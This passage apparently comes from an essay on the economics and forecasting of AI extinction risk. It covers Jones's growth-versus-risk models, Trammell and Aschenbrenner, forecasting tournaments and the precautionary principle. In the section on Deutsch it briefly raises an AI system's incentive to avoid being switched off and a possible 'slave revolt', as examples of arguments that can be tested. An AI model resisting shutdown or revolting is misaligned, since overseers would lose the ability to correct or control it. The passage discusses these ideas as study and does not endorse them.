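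To compare money with lives, Jones starts from the $10 million or so at which Americans typically value a life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. One more year of AI therefore gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses, on average, 1% of something worth six years' consumption, which is 6%. The planner should carry on, and should stop only when

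(value of a year of life) / (a year's consumption) = (growth rate) / (yearly risk of extinction)

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

People put a higher price on life as they get richer, because they have already bought the things they want most. Jones describes this with a standard formula for the welfare u that a person gets from consuming an amount c:

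u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), if γ > 1

The constant ū reflects how much better it is to be alive than dead, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can grow without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and welfare can never rise above ū.

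How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, so the planner should run the AI for 40 years, at a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, a rise of 57% is enough, so the planner should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. The yearly risk matters just as much. At 2% a year, another year of AI costs 12% of a year's consumption and gains only 10%, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whichever value of γ is right.

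Jones dislikes the result for γ = 1 because it implies that an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Economists usually use higher values. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes 1.5 as a central estimate. In Jones's model, that value would mean running the AI for about eight years, with a total extinction risk of 8%.

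Rich and poor people should also disagree about the gamble, which a model with a single planner maximising everyone's welfare doesn't show. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth two and a half years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 years' consumption to someone who consumes twice the average. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the poorer person should want the AI switched on and the richer one should refuse.

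### What longer lives change

In a second model, Jones supposes that AI carries a single risk of extinction at launch and works out the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so people live to 100 on average. In the last column, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% a year | Everyone becomes infinitely rich at once | Growth rises to 10% and people live twice as long |
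|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, because extra money soon adds little to people's wellbeing. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. An accelerationist who wants to justify a large risk would therefore do better to argue from medicine than from income.

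Jones then gives more weight to the distant future, as longtermists would. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls. If it also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even with a γ of 2 or 3, because all later generations live longer too. The figure is so high partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. In his simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

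Both examples assume that people would never live to 200 without AI. Suppose instead that ordinary medicine would achieve this a century later than AI. AI would then give humanity only one additional century in which people live that long, and if humanity has a million years ahead of it, the acceptable risk drops from 1 in 2 to roughly 1 in 20,000. For a longtermist, the acceptable risk therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI is the only way to achieve longer lives or just the fastest.

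*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if people discount the future, quick gains from growth can outweigh an extinction that is certain to come later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, extinction in 200 years would remove less than 2% of the present value of an endless future with constant living standards. Most longtermists would take that as a reason to reject the discount rate.

Jones wrote these models about AI, so they fit it better than a general theory of growth would, but his planner can't spend money to make AI safer or wait for the risk to fall. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of his paper for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause. A coding error affected its original results, and according to a correction in August 2025, the corrected results favour a pause under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the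 certain death of 10% of the population. He accepts that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to more caution.

### What safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) again values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US economic output per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of output a year. In most of his model's scenarios, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

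One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably far too low, because it leaves out the cost of regulations and of safety measures that people take mainly for other reasons. But even 100 times Ord's estimate, or about $10 billion, would be a small fraction of what Jones recommends.

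This result depends heavily on how effective the spending is. If the money reduced a 1% risk by only a tenth, the most people should pay would fall from 5% of output a year to 0.5%. Nobody has yet shown how to spend $300 billion a year on AI safety without wasting most of it.

Jones compares his figures with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By the same reasoning, the growth a country loses by slowing AI counts as spending on safety, and has to be compared with cheaper ways to improve safety. The comparison with Covid shows what Americans accepted in an emergency, but not that they were right to accept it, and many now think the restrictions went too far.

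### Growing out of danger

Longtermists hope that today's danger will pass, and call the present the "time of perils", an idea that Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit and others put forward. Thorstad's doubts about this hope have some merit, because for a long time longtermists said that the danger would pass but did not explain why.

*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner first posted as a draft on an online forum under the name leopold (2019), proposes that existential risk rises and then falls as economies grow. In this account, growth at first brings dangerous technologies to people who are too poor to spend much on safety. As they get richer, they value their lives more and give up more consumption to protect them. Air pollution rose and fell in the same way in many industrial countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner concluded, in an essay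 quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), that faster growth gets people past the peak sooner and so lowers the total risk.

Humanity's chance of surviving a dangerous period depends on the total risk over all its years. If the period lasted 100 years, with a 0.5% chance of extinction each year, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving it. Faster growth that halved the period would improve that chance only if it less than doubled the yearly risk. With 50 years at a yearly risk of 0.8%, the chance of survival would rise to 67%, but at a yearly risk of 1.5% it would fall to 47%.

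In their main model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on which technologies exist, not on how fast people invent them. Doubling the speed of progress then halves the time spent at each level of technology without making any level more dangerous, so it lowers the total risk unless catastrophe was certain anyway. They also add a planner who chooses how much consumption to sacrifice for safety. Faster growth helps this planner because richer people spend more on safety and because a better future is worth more effort to protect now.

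They illustrate this with a simulation in which extinction risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises for another 25 years or so, and then falls. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving for good. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the yearly risk is about a fifth higher right after the leap.

That is a worthwhile gain, but it would disappear if the leap came from AI and carried a one-off extinction risk of 1.1%. Many people who want AI slowed think the risk is at least ten times that.

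The optimistic result holds only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, people continue to value extra consumption too much to spend enough on safety, and extinction is eventually certain. It also requires that society could reduce the danger by spending all its extra income on safety. Aschenbrenner had already warned that a catastrophe might be impossible to avoid if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research brings diminishing returns.

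Thorstad raised a related problem with the 2020 version, according to a summary of *High risk, low reward*. Aschenbrenner had linked risk to how much people consume, although the worst risks probably come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made risk depend on technology, and they think their model now survives the criticism. The change does meet the original objection, but money can only buy safety measures that somebody knows how to provide, and no one yet knows how to guarantee control of an AI far more capable than people.

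The model also depends on governments responding sensibly as their citizens get richer. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments spend much less on preventing catastrophes than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. Rivalry between countries makes the problem worse. The United States was the richest country in the world when it built the hydrogen bomb, and greater wealth helped it build thousands more. If countries see AI as a weapon, they may spend their extra income on an arms race.

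Timing is another difficulty for the argument. A reader of the 2019 draft asked, in *existential risk and economic growth*, why its graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI expect the matter to be settled within 20 to 100 years. The reader noted that faster growth appeared to make extinction more likely over the first century of one graph. Aschenbrenner's argument concerns the chance that humanity ever dies out, so it appeals most to people who care about distant generations. People who care only about those alive today might face more danger from faster growth and never see the safer period.

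### When speed itself is dangerous

Each new technology can also be dangerous while people are developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and they call the risk from existing technologies state risk. A stockpile of nuclear weapons creates state risk every year. The first launch of a superintelligent AI would mainly create transition risk, since the danger might arise only once.

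If each step carries a fixed risk, the total risk of ten steps is the same whether they take one year or ten. Jones's first AI model works this way, so his planner can lower the risk by stopping but not by slowing down. But if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because researchers skip tests, faster growth raises the transition risk.

The best speed then depends on which danger is larger. In the invented example below, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving at today's pace if existing technologies were the only danger. If new developments were the only danger, the chance would be 95% in the second column and 45% in the third. Doubling the pace halves the time people spend with existing technologies, but it makes new developments four times as dangerous per year.

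| Pace of progress | Chance of survival if new developments are fairly safe | Chance of survival if new developments are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 65% | 45% |
| Today's | 78% | 37% |
| Twice today's | 82% | 18% |
| Four times today's | 78% | 4% |

An accelerationist who believes the second column and a longtermist who believes the third can agree on all the mathematics.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if one safety measure protects against many experiments at once, a planner may respond to faster progress by adding enough safety to reduce the total risk. Testing sewage for new viruses is such a measure because it costs the same however many laboratories are at work, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety includes both types of work. Any company can copy a published training method, but each has to spend time examining its own models.

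AI therefore fits the main model badly. The danger people fear most from AI comes from developing it, and companies may make that danger worse by racing. In the main model, all technology also speeds up evenly, including vaccines and other protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technologies speed up but protective measures don't, and humanity's chance of survival falls to zero. Advanced AI might speed up protections too, but releasing a more powerful AI system doesn't ensure that they arrive before the dangers.

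Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation, since strict safety policy is one of the main ways that growth reduces risk in their model. They add that their reasons don't support Andreessen if he means that society should hardly ever sacrifice consumption for safety. *AI acceleration*, an article about the paper in the newsletter Faster, Please!, is less careful and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But it also reports that Aschenbrenner thinks an international race through an explosion in AI capabilities would be extremely dangerous.

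The critical review *existential risk and growth deep dive 2* concluded that the 2020 version should not change anyone's views much. That conclusion is probably too harsh for the later work, which gives a good reason not to slow all technology but a much weaker reason not to slow AI.

### Is standing still dangerous?

Aschenbrenner put the case against stagnation most boldly in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, writing that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". If technology stopped at a level where extinction risk was 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that going backwards would be no better. If the world returned to 1924, life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear stand-offs of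 the twentieth century again, and if they kept repeating the century they would eventually be unlucky.

William MacAskill makes a similar argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if he stays where he is. MacAskill worries that shrinking populations will leave too few researchers to keep technology advancing, and that civilisation will get stuck with engineered pathogens and no good defence against them. Accelerationists often accuse longtermists of wanting stagnation, and this argument counts against that accusation because MacAskill is a founder of longtermism.

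Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised paper with the same title, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which they have to choose between wealth and safety. They also accept that the safest rate can have an upper limit. The business publication 2PM quotes their passage on this limit in *Strategy* (2026), but still takes the paper to undermine calls for a pause in general and tells executives that risk is "outrun".

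But a pause, unlike permanent stagnation, prolongs existing dangers for only a limited time. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, ten more years of them add about one percentage point. A ten-year AI pause would more than offset that if it lowered the risk from AI by two points. Most other research would continue, so people could keep improving vaccines and disease surveillance. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. The case for faster growth also requires some reason to think that a more advanced society would be safe and that getting there faster wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

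Damon Binder's rule, which gave the 22-year wait mentioned earlier, turns this comparison into a stopping point. People should launch superintelligent AI when the danger from it has fallen to

b / (b + r)

where b is the yearly risk of extinction from everything else and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the danger. Bostrom's formula for people alive today has almost the same form, but he counts ordinary deaths as well as threats to all humanity, so he gets much shorter waits.

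Binder designed the rule for AI and assumes that a successful launch would remove all other risks of extinction. If it would remove only half of them, waiting would do less harm, and people should hold out for a safer launch. He also assumes that the other risks never fall to zero by themselves. If they stay constant forever, humanity will certainly die out without superintelligence, so even a very dangerous launch is eventually better than none. If governments could make pandemics and nuclear war much less likely by other means, people could wait longer for a safer launch.

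A government may also use the wrong value of b. If it fears a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it may launch at a 9% risk to everyone, when humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Sharing safety research could then backfire, because a new technique that cut the danger from 12% to 8% might persuade that government to launch at once, before a more patient developer had time to make the system safer.

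## Whether extinction risk can be forecast

Binder's rule, like almost every other calculation about whether to delay AI, requires a numerical estimate of the danger from AI. Toby Ord estimates the total existential risk from all sources over the next hundred years at one in six. Some critics think nobody can know such a number, even roughly. If they are right, longtermists have no usable estimate to put into the calculation, even if they have set it up correctly.

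### Popper's argument

Karl Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against people, above all Marxists, who believed they had found laws of history and could tell which stage would come next. In a preface from 1957, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted them "for strictly logical reasons". His proof has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
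2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step relies on the idea that anyone who could now describe a discovery that scientists will make in 2050 would already have made it.

Popper also pointed out that human history happens only once. Scientists test a law on new cases, but they have no second humanity on which to test a law of history. In a comparison that Farnam Street quotes, he says that people watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee that it would become a butterfly.

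Mises Wire questions the second step. One good reason to doubt it is that people can often predict that they will learn something without knowing what. The biologists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 could not have written out the genome, but they expected to sequence it within 15 years and finished in 13. A forecast that companies will build AI more capable than people is similar. Popper's argument works better against forecasts of whether anyone will learn to control such an AI, because that may depend on an idea that someone could have next year or never.

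### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, applies the argument to forecasts of doom. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast the world's energy supply. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. A forecaster who somehow knew about it would have predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming. That forecast would also have been wrong, because nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

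Deutsch accepts some forecasts. He calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if the outcome depends on future discoveries. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. Deutsch thinks they can't do the same for objects from the far edge of the solar system or beyond. When Walker asked whether people should use estimates like Ord's to decide which existential risks to address, Deutsch answered "absolutely not". But he added that much of Ord's book consists of good arguments that don't depend on the estimates.

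Deutsch accepts the forecast that people will go on changing the atmosphere, even though future knowledge could prove it wrong. His reason is that it comes from a good explanation whose rivals have failed. Some warnings about AI could pass the same test. For example, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. People can criticise that explanation and test it on real systems. Deutsch himself warns that if people build artificial general intelligence and force it to work for them, the most likely route to disaster is a slave revolt. So he accepts discussion of how AI might destroy humanity but objects to attaching a probability to it.

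He also thinks that anyone who names a probability has already lost the argument. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which Walker also hosted, he said that people who answer "one in a million" will hear that even this is far too high, because the end of civilisation would be infinitely bad, and that they must then accept any precaution, however great the sacrifice.

People do argue like this, but they are wrong to treat the loss as infinite. If we count only the 8.3 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,300 expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide every 70 minutes. That would justify very little delay. Deutsch's worry is more reasonable when someone who argues this way counts a billion years of future generations, because removing the same risk would then justify waiting up to 1,000 years.

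Steven Pinker, a psychologist who finds most stories of AI doom preposterous, still defended putting probabilities on predictions. He had followed a betting market on whether Harvard's president would have to resign by the end of the year, and the price moved sensibly with events. Over many such bets, people make money if their probabilities match how often things happen. Pinker also cited Philip Tetlock's finding that people who put numbers on their beliefs and keep revising them forecast better than pundits with big ideas.

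This is good evidence that a probability can be useful even for an event that happens only once. But Pinker's examples come from elections, resignations and terrorist attacks, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right and can try again. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to check the forecast or settle a bet on it. Pinker himself said that numbers may be unreasonable in cases of "spectacular ignorance".

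### Expected values without data

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg use Popper's ideas against strong longtermism. Masrani, in *A case against strong longtermism*, objects to sums like one in an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. It concerns a donor with $10,000 who assumes that:

- a world government has a 1% chance of forming in the next century;
- $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better;
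- the improvement has a 0.1% chance of lasting until civilisation ends;
- a quadrillion people will live in the future.

The donor's share of that $1 billion then does as much good as saving 100 lives. A similar calculation for AI safety gives 100,000 lives. The same money spent on malaria nets would save about three. Masrani objects that researchers carefully measured the effect of the nets, while Greaves and MacAskill made up the other figures. He complains that putting the numbers side by side hides this difference.

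Masrani also argues that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. In one somebody shouts "one", in another somebody shouts "two", and so on. In an endless row of balls that alternate between white and black, half seem to be black. If we rearrange the same balls so that two black ones follow each white one, which we can do without ever running out, two-thirds seem to be black. If each black ball is a future in which humanity dies out, the chance of extinction appears to depend on the order in which we list the futures.

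The third complaint, which Chugg develops in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, is that no evidence could count against strong longtermism. If a calculation ranks malaria nets above AI safety, a longtermist can assume that more people will live in the future, or that an AI safety grant is slightly more likely to work, until the ranking reverses. Masrani adds that somebody could divert money from work on existential risks in the same way, by inventing "super x-risks" that threaten even more people.

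### Would the objections rule out ordinary planning?

The argument about infinity would rule out far too much. Next Tuesday could also go in infinitely many ways, including one for each number somebody might shout. If that made probabilities meaningless, nobody could say that it will probably rain or that malaria nets will probably save lives. Forecasters avoid the problem by sorting futures into a few groups, such as futures where humanity survives until 2100 and futures where it doesn't, and judging how likely each group is. Rearranging the futures inside a group doesn't change that judgement. In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020), Zach Freitas-Groff calls this part of Masrani's case "off-base", but agrees with the warning against utopianism, which means asking living people to suffer for the sake of a perfect future.

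For some forecasts, the average number of future people has no finite value. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that two billion more people will live, a 1 in 4 chance of four billion, a 1 in 8 chance of eight billion, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one billion to the average, so the average grows without limit. Longtermists can avoid this by capping the number of future people, but the cap is another guess, and the result may depend heavily on it.

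People who refuse to use probabilities still have to choose. A donor who counts future lives equally and gives to malaria nets instead of AI safety is acting as if the estimate of 100,000 lives were at least 35,000 times too high. The estimate may well be that far off, but assuming so is itself a judgement about how likely the grant is to work. Masrani also makes such a judgement in arguing that we should favour the present because tomorrow may never come, and longtermists already allow for that uncertainty.

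The complaint about evidence confuses a moral view with its applications. *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)* replies that Masrani treats Greaves and MacAskill's tentative examples as if they followed from strong longtermism itself. A strong longtermist could think that every existing AI safety grant is useless. Data can't refute the claim that future people matter, just as it can't refute the claim that strangers do. But whether a grant reduces the risk is a factual question, and Chugg is right to distrust anyone who can't name a result that would make them stop funding it.

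Masrani's complaint about invented numbers is the strongest of the three. If the first three figures in the world government example are each ten times too high, the final estimate is 1,000 times too high. The grant then does as much good as saving a tenth of a life, and the nets are almost 30 times better. An estimate for malaria nets could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but hardly by a factor of 1,000. Donors and governments should therefore trust speculative estimates much less, and should be especially suspicious when someone has compared many speculative projects and picked the one with the highest figure. This is a good reason not to let such estimates override everything else, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* argues that people who reject strong longtermism still have reason to want far more work on existential risk than is done now.

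Popper's argument doesn't favour going ahead with AI either. If nobody can know what people will discover, nobody can know that they will discover how to control AI in time. Deutsch thinks faster growth of knowledge is civilisation's best protection, but that is also a claim about future knowledge.

### A tournament on human extinction

The most thorough attempt to forecast extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, and 89 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They spent four months explaining their forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations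 and accurately predicted what the other participants would say.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
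| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts only) |

The AI experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views because they had little fear of being embarrassed by forecasts that nobody could check for decades. The people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

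The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. People who worry about extinction are probably more willing to spend months discussing it, so the experts' median forecasts may be too high.

The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public to give the odds of extinction, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities. But even a hundredfold difference would reduce an estimate of 3% to 0.03%.

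### How the early forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

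| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and experts underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Most individuals in both groups did no better than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue.

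AI has continued to surprise forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier expectations. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September that year. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

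Forecasters have not always been so far off. In a survey about AI progress by the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The same forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but AI scored 82%. Todd also found that most people correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. So forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do, but not always how fast it changes the economy.

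### From AI progress to extinction

People who underestimated AI did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction from it, because a forecast of that risk combines two judgements: how likely people are to build AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and how likely such an AI is to do so.

Suppose a forecaster thought in 2022 that there was a 20% chance of such AI this century and a 2% chance that it would kill everyone if built. Multiplying these gives 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress convinces the forecaster that somebody will certainly build it, the estimate rises to 2%, which is five times as high but still below the AI experts' median.

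Test scores are much weaker evidence about the 2%. Fast progress could raise it by giving safety researchers less time, or lower it, since better AI might help them. AI has become far more capable since 2022 without causing a catastrophe. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who fear superintelligence never expected the models of 2026 to cause human extinction.

The tournament results don't show whom to believe about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate participants had been on the early questions and how likely they thought extinction was. One reason is that the people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-term forecasts, so events could not show which side was right.

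In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Looking for such questions is a better use of forecasting than averaging the two figures, and it partly meets Chugg's demand for evidence that could count against a belief in doom.

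### Should governments use these numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that people can forecast rare events when they have either similar past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers have records of millions of car accidents. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones happen. There are no similar cases and no such theory for human extinction from AI, so forecasters have to guess.

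Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little help in judging their extinction forecasts, because it can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. On a common scoring rule, the two would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score.

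That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores differently. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. An organiser could run a test that size, but it would show only who was good at judging rare events in general, and extinction from AI may be nothing like the events in the test.

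Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and many forecasters have links to effective altruism. If Narayanan and Kapoor had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. The tournament's later results weaken the case for that choice, since the experts had given the AI outcomes that occurred about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had.

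They also make a political objection, which doesn't depend on who is more accurate. They argue that in a liberal democracy, a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to stop companies from publishing their models, it owes them a better reason than a guess. This principle is sound, but it also applies to developers. A company that builds superintelligent AI exposes everyone else to whatever danger there is, and reasonable people can reject the company's belief that the AI is safe.

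*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable by showing who is consistently right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this for AI progress, where forecasters can build up a track record, but the argument doesn't help much with extinction.

A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is more damaging. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. The reader asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that they have good arguments about how restrictions would work, even without numbers, but then they have to let the other side use arguments of the same kind. Narayanan and Kapoor have since described AI as a "normal technology", though they stress in *A guide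 to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal doesn't mean predictable.

Another reader pointed out that the forecasts don't measure what a government needs to know. Astronomers can work out how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth if nobody tries to stop it. There is no similar figure for AI, because people create the danger and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway. A forecast of 1% by 2100 therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. Some forecasters may give a low figure because they expect governments to regulate AI strictly, so a government would be mistaken to treat their figure as a reason not to regulate.

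The disagreement over numbers matters more for some proposals than for others. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance among people now alive only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, even a delay that removed the whole risk would fall short. At the AI experts' median of 3%, the delay would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk, and at 12%, more than a sixteenth.

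To be worthwhile, a safety test that delayed a release by one week would need to lower the risk by only about 0.014 percentage points. Even if the superforecasters' figure is right, that is a twenty-sixth of the risk. People who count a billion years of future generations have little reason to argue about whether the risk is 0.4% or 12%, because all of these estimates are far above the minimum at which delay could be worthwhile. They need to know whether the delay would lower the risk at all.

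## Precaution as a rule, and its record

Governments often have to decide about a technology before anyone can reliably quantify its dangers. Under the precautionary principle, they may restrict an activity that threatens serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Critics of AI safety often treat the whole case for slowing AI as an application of this principle.

### Weak and strong versions

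The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counts at least twenty incompatible definitions of the precautionary principle. The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

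A 1998 meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, produced a stronger version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the participants as about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists. Their statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity that might cause such harm.

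*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) uses the legal scholar Richard Stewart's list of four versions of the principle. The table applies them to an imaginary pesticide that might harm fish.

| Version | What it would mean for the pesticide |
|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | The government may regulate it before anyone has proved that it kills fish |
| Margin of safety | Farmers must keep it below the level at which studies have found no harm |
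| Best available technology | Farmers must use the cleanest sprayers on the market, unless the maker shows that there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibitory | Nobody may use it unless the maker shows that there is no appreciable risk |

Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak versions, since people buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. The weak versions are still useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 survey wanted no costly action on global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem. A rule requiring AI companies to test their models fits the weak versions easily, while a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe is the prohibitory version.

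### A rule against everything

Sunstein objects that the strong version gives no guidance. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the rule forbids them all. A government that follows it strictly can't approve a nuclear power station, because the reactor might melt down. But it can't refuse one either, because the coal plant that would run instead pollutes the air and warms the climate.

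He argues that people feel the principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, so a drug's side effects trouble them more than the deaths of patients who never receive it. They also tend to think of nature as kind, and to fear whichever dangers come easily to mind. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

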